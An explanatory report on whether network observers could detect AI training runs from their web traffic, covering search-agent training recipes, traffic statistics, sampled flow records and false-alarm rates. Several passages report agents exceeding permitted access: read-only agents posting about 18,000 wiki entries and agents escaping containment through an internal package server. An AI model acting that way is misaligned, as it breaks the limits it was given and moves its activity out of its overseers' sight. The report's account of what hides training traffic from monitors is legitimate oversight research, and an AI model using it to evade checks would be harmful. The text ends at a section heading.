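# Could external network monitoring detect frontier AI training runs leaking onto the internet?

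## How a training run comes to send requests to the internet, and who can see them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of laboratories build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A training run is the period of computation in which a laboratory's software adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers at its core. Most of this computation takes place inside a data centre and needs no outside connection. But laboratories now also train models to work as agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions, such as web searches, to complete a task. A model that practises web searches during training may send real search requests over the internet.

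In this report, a leak is any request that reaches the public internet from a training run or an evaluation (a test that doesn't change the model's weights), whether or not the developer allowed it. Anyone who carries, answers or records internet traffic might notice leaks without the laboratory's help. That would matter most if laboratories or governments had agreed to pause training and somebody wanted to check that they had stopped. How much an observer could learn depends on what the run sends out and where in the network the observer is.

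### From a batch of tasks to a web request

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text that crawlers have already collected, so there is little need to access the live web at this stage. The requests come from a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks, tools and scoring rules make up the training environment.

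Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, published a full recipe for doing this on the live web, with a small model of 7 billion parameters. Each cycle of their run went like this:

1. The software drew 256 questions from a pool of 80,000.
2. The model attempted every question 16 times. One attempt is a rollout, so a cycle held 4,096 rollouts.
3. Within a rollout the model wrote out some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured line with the name of a tool and a search query or web address. A separate program read that line, ran the search or fetched the page, and added the result to the model's input. This could happen up to ten times before the model gave its answer.
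4. A scoring program compared the answer with the correct one, word by word, and gave it between 0 and 1. An answer in the wrong format got −1.
5. The training algorithm compared each rollout with the other 15 attempts at the same question. In the algorithm's usual form the measure is the rollout's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. One update to the weights then made the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less so.

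The model can therefore make up to 40,960 tool calls before each update to its weights. The number of requests sent could be lower, because a cache answered repeats of recent searches, or higher, because one browsing call could read several pages and failed calls were retried. Zheng and colleagues needed 50 servers just to handle the tool calls, and websites would have received requests from those servers rather than from the machines that held the model.

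A more recent recipe uses fewer but longer rollouts. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Agents-A1 Team, 2026) used 32 questions per update, with 8 rollouts per question and up to 300 tool calls per rollout, or at most 76,800 calls per update. Both models are far smaller than frontier models. The large laboratories publish no such figures, so these recipes help explain how training generates requests but give only a rough idea of how many a frontier run would send.

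Whether a training run's searches reach the web depends on whether its search tool queries the live web or a substitute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) says that training with live search is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and describes several systems that simulate it instead. One of them, WebSailor-V2, uses a simulator for quick experiments and the real web for the final stage of training. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mix, with an offline copy of Wikipedia as the simulated part. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026), the agent trained entirely on a stored snapshot of the web and used live search only afterwards, so websites would have received no requests from its training.

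Tool traffic is the traffic that may need to leave the data centre: searches, page fetches, software package downloads and calls to outside services. Gradients, the computed corrections to the weights, pass between chips over internal networks. If a run spans several sites, gradients and weights cross long distances, but normally over private or encrypted links. Package downloads often stay inside too. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described internal mirrors that supplied packages so that the agents' containers did not contact public registries. Some background traffic remains. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, reported from the company's announcement that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on cached web pages but still needs outside connections to run and monitor the experiments.

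### Three kinds of leak

**Access the developer allowed.** DeepResearcher is a clear example. Its developer chose to train on the live web and built the servers that fetch pages. This kind of traffic should be plentiful and fairly regular, but the developer can stop it at any time.

**Agents can use allowed access in ways the developer did not intend.** A request to read a page carries text in its address, and some sites store or act on that text, so an agent with permission only to read can sometimes write. In one 2026 incident, agents permitted only to read the web left about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues (2026). Leaks like this may travel by the same route as permitted traffic and stand out mainly by their content.

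**Access after containment failed.** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes RL runs in May and June 2026 in which OpenAI had not enabled internet access for many of the environments. Agents reached the internet anyway through an internal package server that had its own connection. This kind of leak helps an observer because a developer cannot disguise a leak it does not know about. But observers cannot count on one happening, and the traffic may take odd routes through other people's machines.

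### Why tests and products look the same

A run counts as training because it updates the model's weights, and that update happens internally. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes this sequence for another search agent: the agent finishes its report, a judge scores it, and the score is used to update the weights. An evaluation can involve the same searches and page fetches without the update. OpenAI's technical report describes one container system for both training and evaluation workloads.

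The volume of traffic does not show whether it comes from training or evaluation either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a finding by the independent evaluator METR that OpenAI's July experiments with a cybersecurity test launched "tens of thousands of agents". He took this as a glimpse of the scale of OpenAI's training experiments, although OpenAI calls that test an evaluation. A few weeks earlier, Willison (2026) had puzzled over a "training run" in OpenAI's timeline that he first suspected was an evaluation. He had the company's own description, which an observer of network traffic would not have. Von Arx and colleagues had thousands of the wiki posts to read and were still unsure whether the agents' task was part of training or testing.

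Product traffic can also be confused with training traffic, because a chat assistant that looks something up for a customer sends searches and page fetches much like a rollout's. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reported that researchers found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for OpenAI's chatbot, alongside the suspected agents' edits on the wiki.

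Collecting training data is an in-between case. Before any RL, the Agents-A1 Team had strong existing models carry out research tasks on the real internet and kept the good attempts as training examples. Those requests served training, but no weights had to change while the models sent them.

### What encryption hides, and from whom

To fetch a page, the tool server first sends the site's name to a resolver, part of the domain name system (DNS), which returns the site's numerical address. The server then connects to the machine at that address, sets up encryption keys with it and sends the request.

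An ordinary secure (HTTPS) connection encrypts the exact page requested, the search terms, any text the agent submits and everything that comes back. Observers along the route can still see the two network addresses, the times and the approximate amount of data. They can usually see the site's name too, because the connection's opening message carries it unencrypted, though a newer extension (Encrypted Client Hello) can hide it if both ends support it. The party that decrypts the request can read everything.

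**The operator of the site visited** can log the full request, its time and its source address, but cannot see requests to other sites. A search provider is especially well placed because it receives the queries themselves, often under a paying customer's account. The source address may not show where a request originated, since it may belong to a shared gateway, a proxy or Tor, a network that relays traffic to hide its origin.

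**A public service that relays or archives requests.** Wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners keep what visitors submit, and some publish it. Reuters found that most of the sites that investigators of the 2026 leaks had identified were of these types, including link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Outsiders can read published content without special access, sometimes months later. What survives depends on the service. The German wiki's software, for example, saved edits longer than 64 characters, but shorter ones could be lost. If the service fetches pages on an agent's behalf, the destination's log shows the service's address, not the agent's.

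**Content delivery networks (CDNs)** such as Cloudflare and Akamai answer requests on behalf of many websites, and normally decrypt the requests to do so. A CDN can therefore read their content, as a site's operator can, and compare one visitor's behaviour across all its customers' sites. CDNs also make it harder for observers elsewhere on the path to tell which site a request is for, because thousands of unrelated sites may share the same IP addresses.

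The operator of a **domain-name resolver** learns which names a client looked up and when, but not which pages the client read. Encrypted DNS hides the lookups from the network in between, but not from the resolver. Caching leaves a larger gap in the operator's view. If hundreds of rollouts visit one site within a few minutes, the laboratory's own servers may store the address and send only one lookup. Cached names also expire. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on office computers. It could link a connection behind a shared CDN to a named AI provider for only one to five minutes, while the name was still in the computer's cache, even though it ran on the computer itself, a far better position than any outsider's.

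**The cloud host.** If a laboratory rents its machines, the cloud company knows which customer's machine opened each connection, where it went and how much data it carried. The company normally can't read encrypted content, but no one else outside the laboratory has better evidence of who is responsible. Outsiders can learn much less. Investigators traced some of the 2026 activity to addresses of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Reuters could add only that OpenAI sometimes uses Azure. Microsoft could presumably look up the customer. If a laboratory owns its data centres, no cloud company has this information.

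A **backbone carrier** joins the networks of internet providers, cloud companies and countries, so it sees the widest range of traffic, but in the least detail. It typically keeps flow records, which give a connection's addresses, ports, times, and packet and byte counts, but not its content or the site's name. It usually builds these records from a small sample of packets.

| Vantage point | Content | Destination name | Source | Main blind spot |
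|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visited | Yes | Its own | Connecting address | All other sites |
| Public relay or archive | What passes through it or stays on it | Often | Connecting address, not always public | Activity elsewhere, deleted entries |
| CDN | Yes, for its customers' sites | Yes, for its customers' sites | Connecting address | Sites it does not serve |
| Domain-name resolver | No | Yes | Client's or gateway's address | Cached lookups, pages read |
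| Cloud host | Not if encrypted | Sometimes | Machine and customer account | Other clouds, private data centres |
| Backbone carrier | No | Not in flow records | Address only | Most packets, if it samples |

### Four questions in one

Whether outsiders could detect a training run is really four questions, and evidence that answers one of them may do nothing for the next.

**Is the traffic automated?** The speed, regularity or volume of traffic tends to show whether a program is sending it. But so many programs use the internet that knowing traffic is automated does little to narrow down its source.

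**Is the program an AI agent?** Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. In their small test, two rules based only on the behaviour of processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detection program flagged none, because it also checked the identity of the remote service. An outside observer rarely sees the connection between an agent and its model, though a website may be able to use the agent's own words as evidence.

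By September 2026 volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the posts, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell whose agents had written them. Account names and cloud addresses give some evidence of which laboratory runs an agent. A customer record from the cloud host would be much stronger evidence, but only the host has it.

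**Is training under way?** Nobody at any of the six vantage points receives the scores or the weight updates. Unless an agent writes publicly about its own situation, an outsider has to infer training from the pattern of requests: which tasks recur, how many attempts run in parallel, and whether the traffic pauses and changes when the weights are updated.

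## The traffic pattern a training run should produce

Inferring training from web requests requires knowing what training traffic looks like. Published recipes for training search agents partly support the natural guess that it is bursty and homogeneous, with thousands of rollouts starting together, stopping together and researching the same few questions. The recipes also include techniques that weaken this pattern. Developers adopted these techniques to save time and money, not to hide anything.

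### Where bursts and repeats would come from

A step is one cycle of rollouts, scoring and a weight update. In the standard RL loop, these stages run one after another, according to *DORA* (2026), which presents a system for training language models. Usually only the rollouts need the web. In a synchronised run, the next batch of rollouts waits for the update to finish, so web requests should stop near the end of each step and then resume all at once. Zheng and colleagues had to handle these bursts when they developed DeepResearcher. They give 4,096 as an example of how many searches and page fetches could arrive at once, which is the number of rollouts in one of their steps.

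Traffic in each burst should rise steeply, decline slowly and then stop for a while, because rollouts vary so much in length. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, trained a search agent called ASearcher and found that the longest rollouts made dozens more tool calls than the shortest. Most rollouts in a step finish early, while a few long ones keep sending requests.

The repeats come from the grouped attempts at each question, which all start from identical text. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) stored the results of tool calls and could reuse them for up to 70% of later calls. But its agents used terminals, databases and video tools, not the live web.

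For web search, the evidence conflicts. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports that attempts at the same problem often share most of their queries. *ModalSearcher* (2026) measured much less repetition in an agent that searches for text and images. Within a group of six attempts, only 18–22% of calls repeated an earlier query, and some of those may be repeats within a single attempt. However, counting only exact matches misses differently worded queries that can lead to the same pages, and larger groups give each query more chances to recur. The measured figure still deserves more weight than *InfoAgent*'s general remark.

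### How many requests one step sends

Suppose, for illustration, that a training step has 256 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, as in DeepResearcher. If we assume 20 web calls per rollout, the step makes 256 × 16 × 20 = 81,920 requests. If we also assume that the step takes ten minutes, that averages about 137 requests a second. Other recipes can help to check these two assumptions.

A ten-minute step is realistic for a small run. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with live search and page fetching, using 64 tasks and 8 rollouts per task. One iteration took 592 seconds, but an iteration took 2,102 seconds (35 minutes) when the separate model that summarised web pages ran on a single chip. Step length can therefore depend heavily on the supporting hardware.

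Twenty calls looks low for newer agents. Gao and colleagues allowed their largest model 128 turns per rollout, and its tool calls climbed during training to around 40, with peaks of 70. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. The company's help page, *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, gives averages of 74 search keywords and 206 web addresses found. At 74 searches per rollout, the example would produce 303,104 searches per step, or 505 a second over ten minutes, although rollouts that long would probably take longer. Moonshot describes its search tool as internal, so many of those searches may never leave the company's network.

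| Recipe | Tasks × rollouts per task | Web or tool calls per rollout | Calls per step | Average over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 256 × 16 | 20 (assumed) | 81,920 | 137 a second |
| DeepResearcher | 256 × 16 | At most 10 | At most 40,960 | 68 a second |
| Agents-A1 | 32 × 8 | At most 300 | At most 76,800 | 128 a second |
| *ModalSearcher* | 96 × 6 | 20 (assumed) | 11,520 | 19 a second |
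| Cao and colleagues | 64 × 8 | 20 (assumed) | 10,240 | 17 a second |

Rate limits also spread out the traffic. Zheng and colleagues mention that search and model providers may accept only 200 requests a second, for example. If one such limit applied to every call in the example step, the opening 4,096 calls would take about 20 seconds to clear and the whole step would take at least seven minutes. The provider would see one customer sending requests steadily at the limit for minutes at a time instead of a brief spike.

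How much anyone notices depends on where the requests go. Suppose each task leads to 40 websites, with no overlap between tasks. The 81,920 requests are then spread over 10,240 sites, each of which gets eight in ten minutes. Few site operators would notice that, though a search provider might. Some recipes concentrate the traffic even more. Cao and colleagues buy their searches from one company, Serper, and their page fetches from another, Jina, as do Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *QUEST*. The websites would presumably receive requests from Jina's addresses, while an observer near the training cluster would see connections to two companies and little else.

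### Three measures of the pattern

To test for bursts, an observer can count requests in equal windows of, say, one minute. Suppose that in the example, all 81,920 requests go out in the first eight minutes of each ten-minute step and none in the last two, during scoring and the update. Each minute then has either 10,240 requests or none, and the mean is 8,192.

The **variance-to-mean ratio** is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. Independent requests at a steady rate give a ratio of 1. In the example, the on-off rhythm contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 10,240², or 16,777,216. Random scatter adds another 8,192, and dividing the total by the mean gives 2,049. The ratio depends heavily on the window length. It falls to 35 with one-second windows, and with ten-minute windows the rhythm disappears because every window holds one whole step.

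**Autocorrelation** is the correlation between the series of counts and a copy of itself shifted by a fixed lag. If N(t) is the count in minute t and m is the mean, the autocorrelation at lag k is the sum of (N(t) − m)(N(t+k) − m) divided by the sum of (N(t) − m)². In the example, it is almost exactly 1 at a lag of ten minutes and −0.25 at five minutes. It falls to about 0.38 at eleven minutes, so an observer who doesn't know the step length has to try many lags. Rollouts also get longer as a model learns to make more calls, which changes the step length, so the peak will blur over a long recording.

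**Destination overlap** tests for homogeneity. For two source addresses, it is the number of sites both contacted divided by the number that either contacted (the Jaccard index). Let each rollout in the example visit 20 of its task's 40 sites at random:

- If every rollout has its own address, two rollouts of the same task share about 10 sites out of 30, an overlap of 0.33. Rollouts of different tasks have an overlap of 0.
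- If the software scatters individual requests at random over 50 addresses, the overlap between any two addresses is about 0.07.
- If everything leaves through one address, there is no pair to compare. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a dedicated server that handles all external calls during training, which could have this effect.
- If all requests go to Serper and Jina, the overlap is 1, but it would also be 1 for any two other customers of both companies. Only the search provider could do better, by comparing the queries themselves.

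All these values assume the observer has separated the run's traffic from everything else. Suppose the run's traffic is instead mixed with 600,000 unrelated requests a minute. If the unrelated traffic fluctuates randomly by 1% from minute to minute, the ten-minute autocorrelation falls from 1 to 0.31. With 5% fluctuations, it falls to 0.02, which is effectively zero. Being able to sort traffic by customer account may therefore matter more than the choice of statistic.

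### What smooths the bursts and hides the repeats

**Asynchronous training.** Synchronised training leaves expensive chips idle while they wait for the slowest rollout. In asynchronous RL, rollouts and weight updates run at the same time on separate chips. Gao and colleagues start an update as soon as enough rollouts have finished, and a long rollout can continue through several versions of the weights. *Part II* (2025), on a training system called ROLL Flash, describes rollouts that run continuously, without pausing for the training stage. This leaves no quiet stage, so the first two measures have little to detect.

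Industrial developers increasingly use the technique, according to *PEARL* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large general-purpose model whose developers built a fully asynchronous system for its agent training.

Asynchronous training may still produce some rhythm in the traffic. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that existing asynchronous systems leave chips idle because rollouts and training still partly depend on each other. An outsider would notice this only if rollouts paused or slowed, and *PEARL* describes idle time on the training chips, which need not interrupt web requests. But even a small slowdown in rollouts could be detectable. If the example's rate fell by 10% for two minutes in every ten, the variance-to-mean ratio would still be about 15 and the ten-minute autocorrelation 0.93. These figures apply only to isolated traffic with a perfectly regular step, and asynchronous steps are unlikely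 to be that regular.

Other designs fall in between. *Iris* (2026) trains against live search but interrupts unfinished rollouts and resumes them later under newer weights, which should cut off the long tail of each burst. Its scoring model runs inside the training cluster, so scoring needs no outside service. QUEST's scoring program, however, retrieves the web pages the agent cites, because part of the score depends on whether they support its claims. Some of those pages may come from a cache, but requests that reach the web could create traffic during the otherwise quiet part of a step.

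**Caching** removes the repeated requests that would reveal homogeneity. At a 20% hit rate, about what *ModalSearcher* reports, the example run sends 65,536 requests per step instead of 81,920, or 109 a second. At 70%, it sends 24,576, or 41 a second. If all rollouts share an exact-match cache, each distinct query leaves the cluster only once, and only the developer can see the repeats.

The caches differ in how much they cover. *ModalSearcher* shares results only within one group of attempts. It used about 5,800 training examples four times each, at 96 per step, so each question would come back after roughly 60 steps, or ten hours at ten minutes a step. With a group cache, the repeated searches would go out to the internet again. DeepResearcher's cache, which kept search results for a period such as seven days, would answer them without new traffic. Xie and colleagues also reuse stored results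 when a new query is similar to an old one. In *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), only queries missing from a shared cache reach the live web, but the developers refresh the cache periodically to keep it current.

A developer can also fill the cache before training starts. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) had an existing model attempt each training example five times with live tools, then used the stored results to answer every tool call during RL. *LiteResearcher* (2026) gathered relevant web pages in advance and trained its agent on the local copy. In both cases the web traffic came before the run, so an observer who treated requests as a sign of training in progress would get the timing wrong.

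**Mixed tasks** spread a run's requests across more destinations. The GLM-5 developers trained the model on more than 10,000 software engineering environments, together with terminal tasks and difficult search questions. If only a third of the rollouts in the example searched the web, the run would send about 46 requests a second, and two addresses chosen at random would be less likely to have a site in common.

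A newer method, described in *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model one attempt per question instead of several and compares that attempt's score with the batch average. Training stayed stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model. A step of 4,096 different questions would send as many requests as the example, but with almost none of the overlap from shared questions. There is no evidence that frontier laboratories train this way, although cheaper training would be reason enough to try it.

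### Tests, crawlers and people

Evaluations are the hardest to tell apart from training, because developers often run the same test question many times. Gao and colleagues had their finished agent make 16 separate attempts at each test problem and then combined the conclusions, which produces the same kind of repetition as 16 training rollouts. Identical questions, such as those investigators found in the wiki incident, therefore do not prove training. All of an agent's live web searches can even come from its tests, as they did in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*.

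Gradual change may be a better clue than repetition, because a model's behaviour changes as it trains. ASearcher made more tool calls as training went on, and *ModalSearcher*'s agent repeated its own searches less over 110 steps. A search provider that could follow one customer for days might see similar questions produce longer and less repetitive series of searches. A fixed model under test should show no such trend. A laboratory testing successive versions of a model would produce one, but those tests would also be a sign that training was under way. No published study appears to have looked for this trend in real traffic.

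Crawler traffic is steadier. In *AI Pulse*, Akamai data scientist Lester (2025) looked at the hourly traffic of crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. He found no daily rhythm, only small spikes and dips that reminded him of a computer cluster restarting. Asynchronous training could look much the same in hourly figures, which are also too coarse to show a ten-minute step. The destinations should differ more, because a crawler collects pages in bulk, whereas a rollout usually starts with a search and opens a few of the results.

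Traffic that people trigger usually rises and falls with their daily schedule. Lester found that page fetches for ChatGPT and Perplexity users fell at night in most regions, but fetches by Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent bot, did not. This disproved his hypothesis that a daily rhythm would distinguish user-driven bots from automated ones.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, a study of 11.7 million model requests on a commercial platform for AI agents. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. But automated triggers rather than people started 35.8% of the tasks, and those were spread much more evenly over the day. Many of them recurred, and the typical recurring task belonged to a group that ran about every five and a half minutes. A job that runs for eight minutes in every ten would match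 the training example exactly on the first two measures.

Individual agents also produce bursty traffic. *AgentLens* (2026) found that they alternate between waiting for the model and running tools. With many independent users, these small bursts mostly average out. If each user's task sends 20 requests within a minute, the variance-to-mean ratio is about 20.

The table compares idealised traffic patterns that each average 8,192 requests a minute. The user-driven case assumes twelve hours of day and twelve of night, with the night-time drop that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues measured.

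| Traffic | Variance-to-mean ratio | Autocorrelation at 5 minutes | Autocorrelation at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised training | 2,049 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Training with a 10% dip | 15 | −0.23 | 0.93 |
| Fully asynchronous training, or a steady crawler | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent user tasks of 20 requests, steady rate | About 20 | 0 | 0 |
| User-driven traffic over a whole day | 4,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

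Over a whole day, ordinary users' traffic scores as burstier than synchronised training traffic because people sleep. It also has a high autocorrelation at a lag of ten minutes, but the value is just as high at five minutes, where the training example's is negative. An observer would therefore have to subtract the daily cycle or compare counts within a single hour. Night is probably the best time to look, since a run that continues around the clock makes up a larger share of the traffic while most people are asleep.

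## What sampled backbone records can reveal and how often they mislead

The traffic measures above apply to an observer who sees every request a training run sends. Backbone carriers keep much less complete records, mostly to plan capacity and spot attacks.

### How routers make flow records

Data crosses the internet in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. When a packet arrives, a router that keeps flow records reads its source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol. If the router's table already has an entry with the same values, the router adds the packet to that entry's counts. Otherwise it opens a new entry. When the connection ends or a timer runs out, the router sends the finished record to a collecting server, usually in the IPFIX format or a closely related one. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines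 the IPFIX format.

Carriers don't store every packet at large connection points. *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (Feamster, 2016) explains that the equipment is expensive and produces more data than a carrier can reasonably send back to a data centre. Even flow records can strain a router. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) cites a Cisco analysis in which one router spent up to 68% of its processor time on them, with an average of 65,000 flows in memory. Routers are faster now, but they also handle more traffic.

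Most large networks use packet sampling, in which a router records only one in every N packets it forwards. Feamster studied seven internet providers that together served about half of US broadband subscribers. Most sampled 1 packet in 1,000, and none sampled more sparsely than 1 in 8,000. DE-CIX's Frankfurt exchange point, where many networks meet to swap traffic, samples 1 in 10,000, according to the company's *Access data flow information with IPFIX Export*. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026) note in *XNET* that rates of 1 in 1,000 or sparser are still not unusual in large networks.

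### How much of a training run survives sampling

At 1-in-N sampling, the router skips any given packet with probability 1 − 1/N. It skips all n packets of a flow with probability (1 − 1/N)^n, so the chance that the flow leaves any record is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^n

| Packets in the flow | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a short request and reply) | 2.0% | 0.25% | 0.20% |
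| 200 (a larger page) | 18% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 5,000 (a long-lived connection) | 99% | 46% | 39% |

Suppose each of the 81,920 requests in the example training step opens its own connection and takes 20 packets. If the observer samples 1 in 1,000 packets, the step leaves about 1,620 records. If 5% of the connections cross the observer's links, it leaves about 81. At an exchange point that samples 1 in 10,000 packets, the same 5% would leave about eight.

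If the software reuses connections instead, the same packets travel in fewer, longer flows. An observer near the training cluster would then record almost every long connection to a search provider but couldn't count the searches inside each one.

The rhythm of a synchronised run survives sampling well. If the observer has already isolated the run's traffic and keeps a fraction p of its connections at random, the variance-to-mean ratio falls from 2,049 to 1 + 2,048p. The table applies this formula to the example with one-minute windows.

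| What the observer records | Records per step | Variance-to-mean ratio | Autocorrelation at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 81,920 | 2,049 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 packets, all links | About 1,620 | 42 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000 packets, 5% of connections | About 81 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10,000 packets, 5% of connections | About 8 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

An autocorrelation of 0.67 would show up clearly after a day of ten-minute steps. This assumes that the observer has isolated the run, but 81 records in ten minutes would be very hard to find in a carrier's full data.

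Destination overlap is much harder to detect. If two rollouts of the same task, each with its own address, have 10 sites in common, the chance that at least one of those sites appears in both rollouts' records is about 0.4% at 1-in-1,000 sampling on all links. Most records would also contain only one sampled packet, which doesn't show how long the connection lasted or how much data it carried.

Tests on real traffic show that this loss matters. *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) sampled traffic recorded on a large US carrier's network in four ways and ran three detection methods on the results. All four made detection worse, and random packet sampling, the easiest to implement, did the most damage. *Where to Sample* (Amado, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tested two newer machine-learning detectors on 84 recorded attacks and found that they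 often did worse than random guessing under heavy packet sampling.

However, sampled records can reveal a lot when the observer knows which addresses to look for. Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues (2020), in *A Haystack Full of Needles*, sent the traffic of 96 smart-home devices through one home connection of a European internet provider. In an average hour, the provider's sampled records showed only about 16% of the server addresses the devices contacted, but more than 75% of the busiest tenth. Using lists of the servers each product uses, the researchers found that about 20% of the provider's 15 million lines had at least one of the tested products. The method failed for devices that relied only on shared infrastructure such as CDNs.

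An observer who can install new equipment may be able to avoid these losses. Amado and colleagues had a programmable switch update its traffic statistics with every packet, then pass on only some of the summaries. Detection stayed effective when they cut the number of summaries passed on by a factor of a thousand. But their design suits links with a limited number of simultaneous connections, such as those inside a data centre, and they did not test it against deliberate evasion.

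Papastergiou and colleagues kept every domain-name packet and every packet to or from rarely contacted addresses, but only some of the traffic to popular services. On a university network's 100-gigabit link, this cut the volume by 78–84%. This method might preserve an agent's visits to obscure websites but discard most of its searches if they went to a busy search company.

### Why most alarms would be false

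If a detector flags a source as a training run, the chance that the flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined sources that are training runs.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a small office network that logs a million events a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving ten log entries, so 20 entries in a million belong to an intrusion. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

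P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less, because cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers the 66% only to about 58%. Axelsson also argues that people stop taking an alarm seriously well before most of its warnings are false. He drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, and had no experiments on security staff to support this.

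The problem is worse for training runs. Suppose 10 of a million automated sources are training runs, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a flagged source would have a 0.9% chance of being a training run. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the alarms to be real. Nobody knows the number of training sources, and a 90% detection rate would be impressive with sampled records.

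The absence of a flag is also hard to interpret. An unflagged source is almost certainly innocent, but that was almost certain before the test. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular laboratory is training should lower that estimate to about 9% if the detector doesn't flag it. This assumes that the detector catches 90% of runs, including those somebody is trying to hide.

### What a second clue or a short list adds

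Odds make the effect of further evidence easier to follow. In the example, the odds of training start at 10 to 999,990. Each clue multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the clue if the source is a training run divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. The detector's ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which raises the odds to about 9 to 1,000. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise them to about 8 to 1, leaving the observer with about eight true alarms and one false one.

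Mai and colleagues describe a detector for port scans, in which a machine probes many addresses for openings. The detector updates a likelihood ratio after each connection succeeds or fails, and can spot a scanner after only about six connections. But the version for backbone links treats a flow with a single packet as a failed connection. Packet sampling leaves many ordinary connections with only one recorded packet, so innocent machines resemble scanners. Observing more connections doesn't help much if the same flaw affects all of them.

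Independent clues would also be hard to find for training runs. The scheduled job described earlier produces both bursts and a ten-minute rhythm, so those two clues are not independent. If half of the 1,000 false alarms also passed the second test, the observer would have about eight true alarms and 500 false ones. A better second clue would come from another kind of evidence, such as the owner of the address or the text of the searches.

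Monitors could also wait before responding, since a training run may last for weeks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm. Waiting should filter out chance coincidences, but it won't filter out a scheduled job that looks like training week after week.

Narrowing the list of sources helps more. Suppose the observer examines only 200 sources, all at addresses that belong to known laboratories or to machines reserved for them, and that these include 8 of the 10 training runs. The same detector now gives about 7 true alarms and 0.2 false ones. The observer misses the two runs outside the list, but almost every alarm is real.

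Shared cloud addresses undo much of this gain. If the address ranges used by the eight runs also contain 50,000 automated sources belonging to other customers, the detector raises about 50 more false alarms. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so the list goes out of date. A shared gateway can put many customers' traffic behind one address, so the observer can't test each customer's traffic separately.

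Even for addresses that only laboratories use, the 0.1% false-positive rate may be too low, because it applies to ordinary automated traffic. The innocent sources on the short list are the laboratories' own crawlers, products and evaluations, which look much more like training. If the detector mistakes 30% of them for training, it produces about 58 false alarms.

| What the observer examines | Training sources | Other sources | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
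|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All automated sources | 10 | 999,990 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All automated sources, with two independent clues | 10 | 999,990 | 0.0001% | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Short list | 8 | 192 | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.2 | 97% |
| Shared cloud ranges | 8 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| Short list, with traffic that resembles training | 8 | 192 | 30% | 7.2 | 58 | 11% |

The last row is probably closest to the real problem, although the 30% is a guess.

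### Who holds wide-area records

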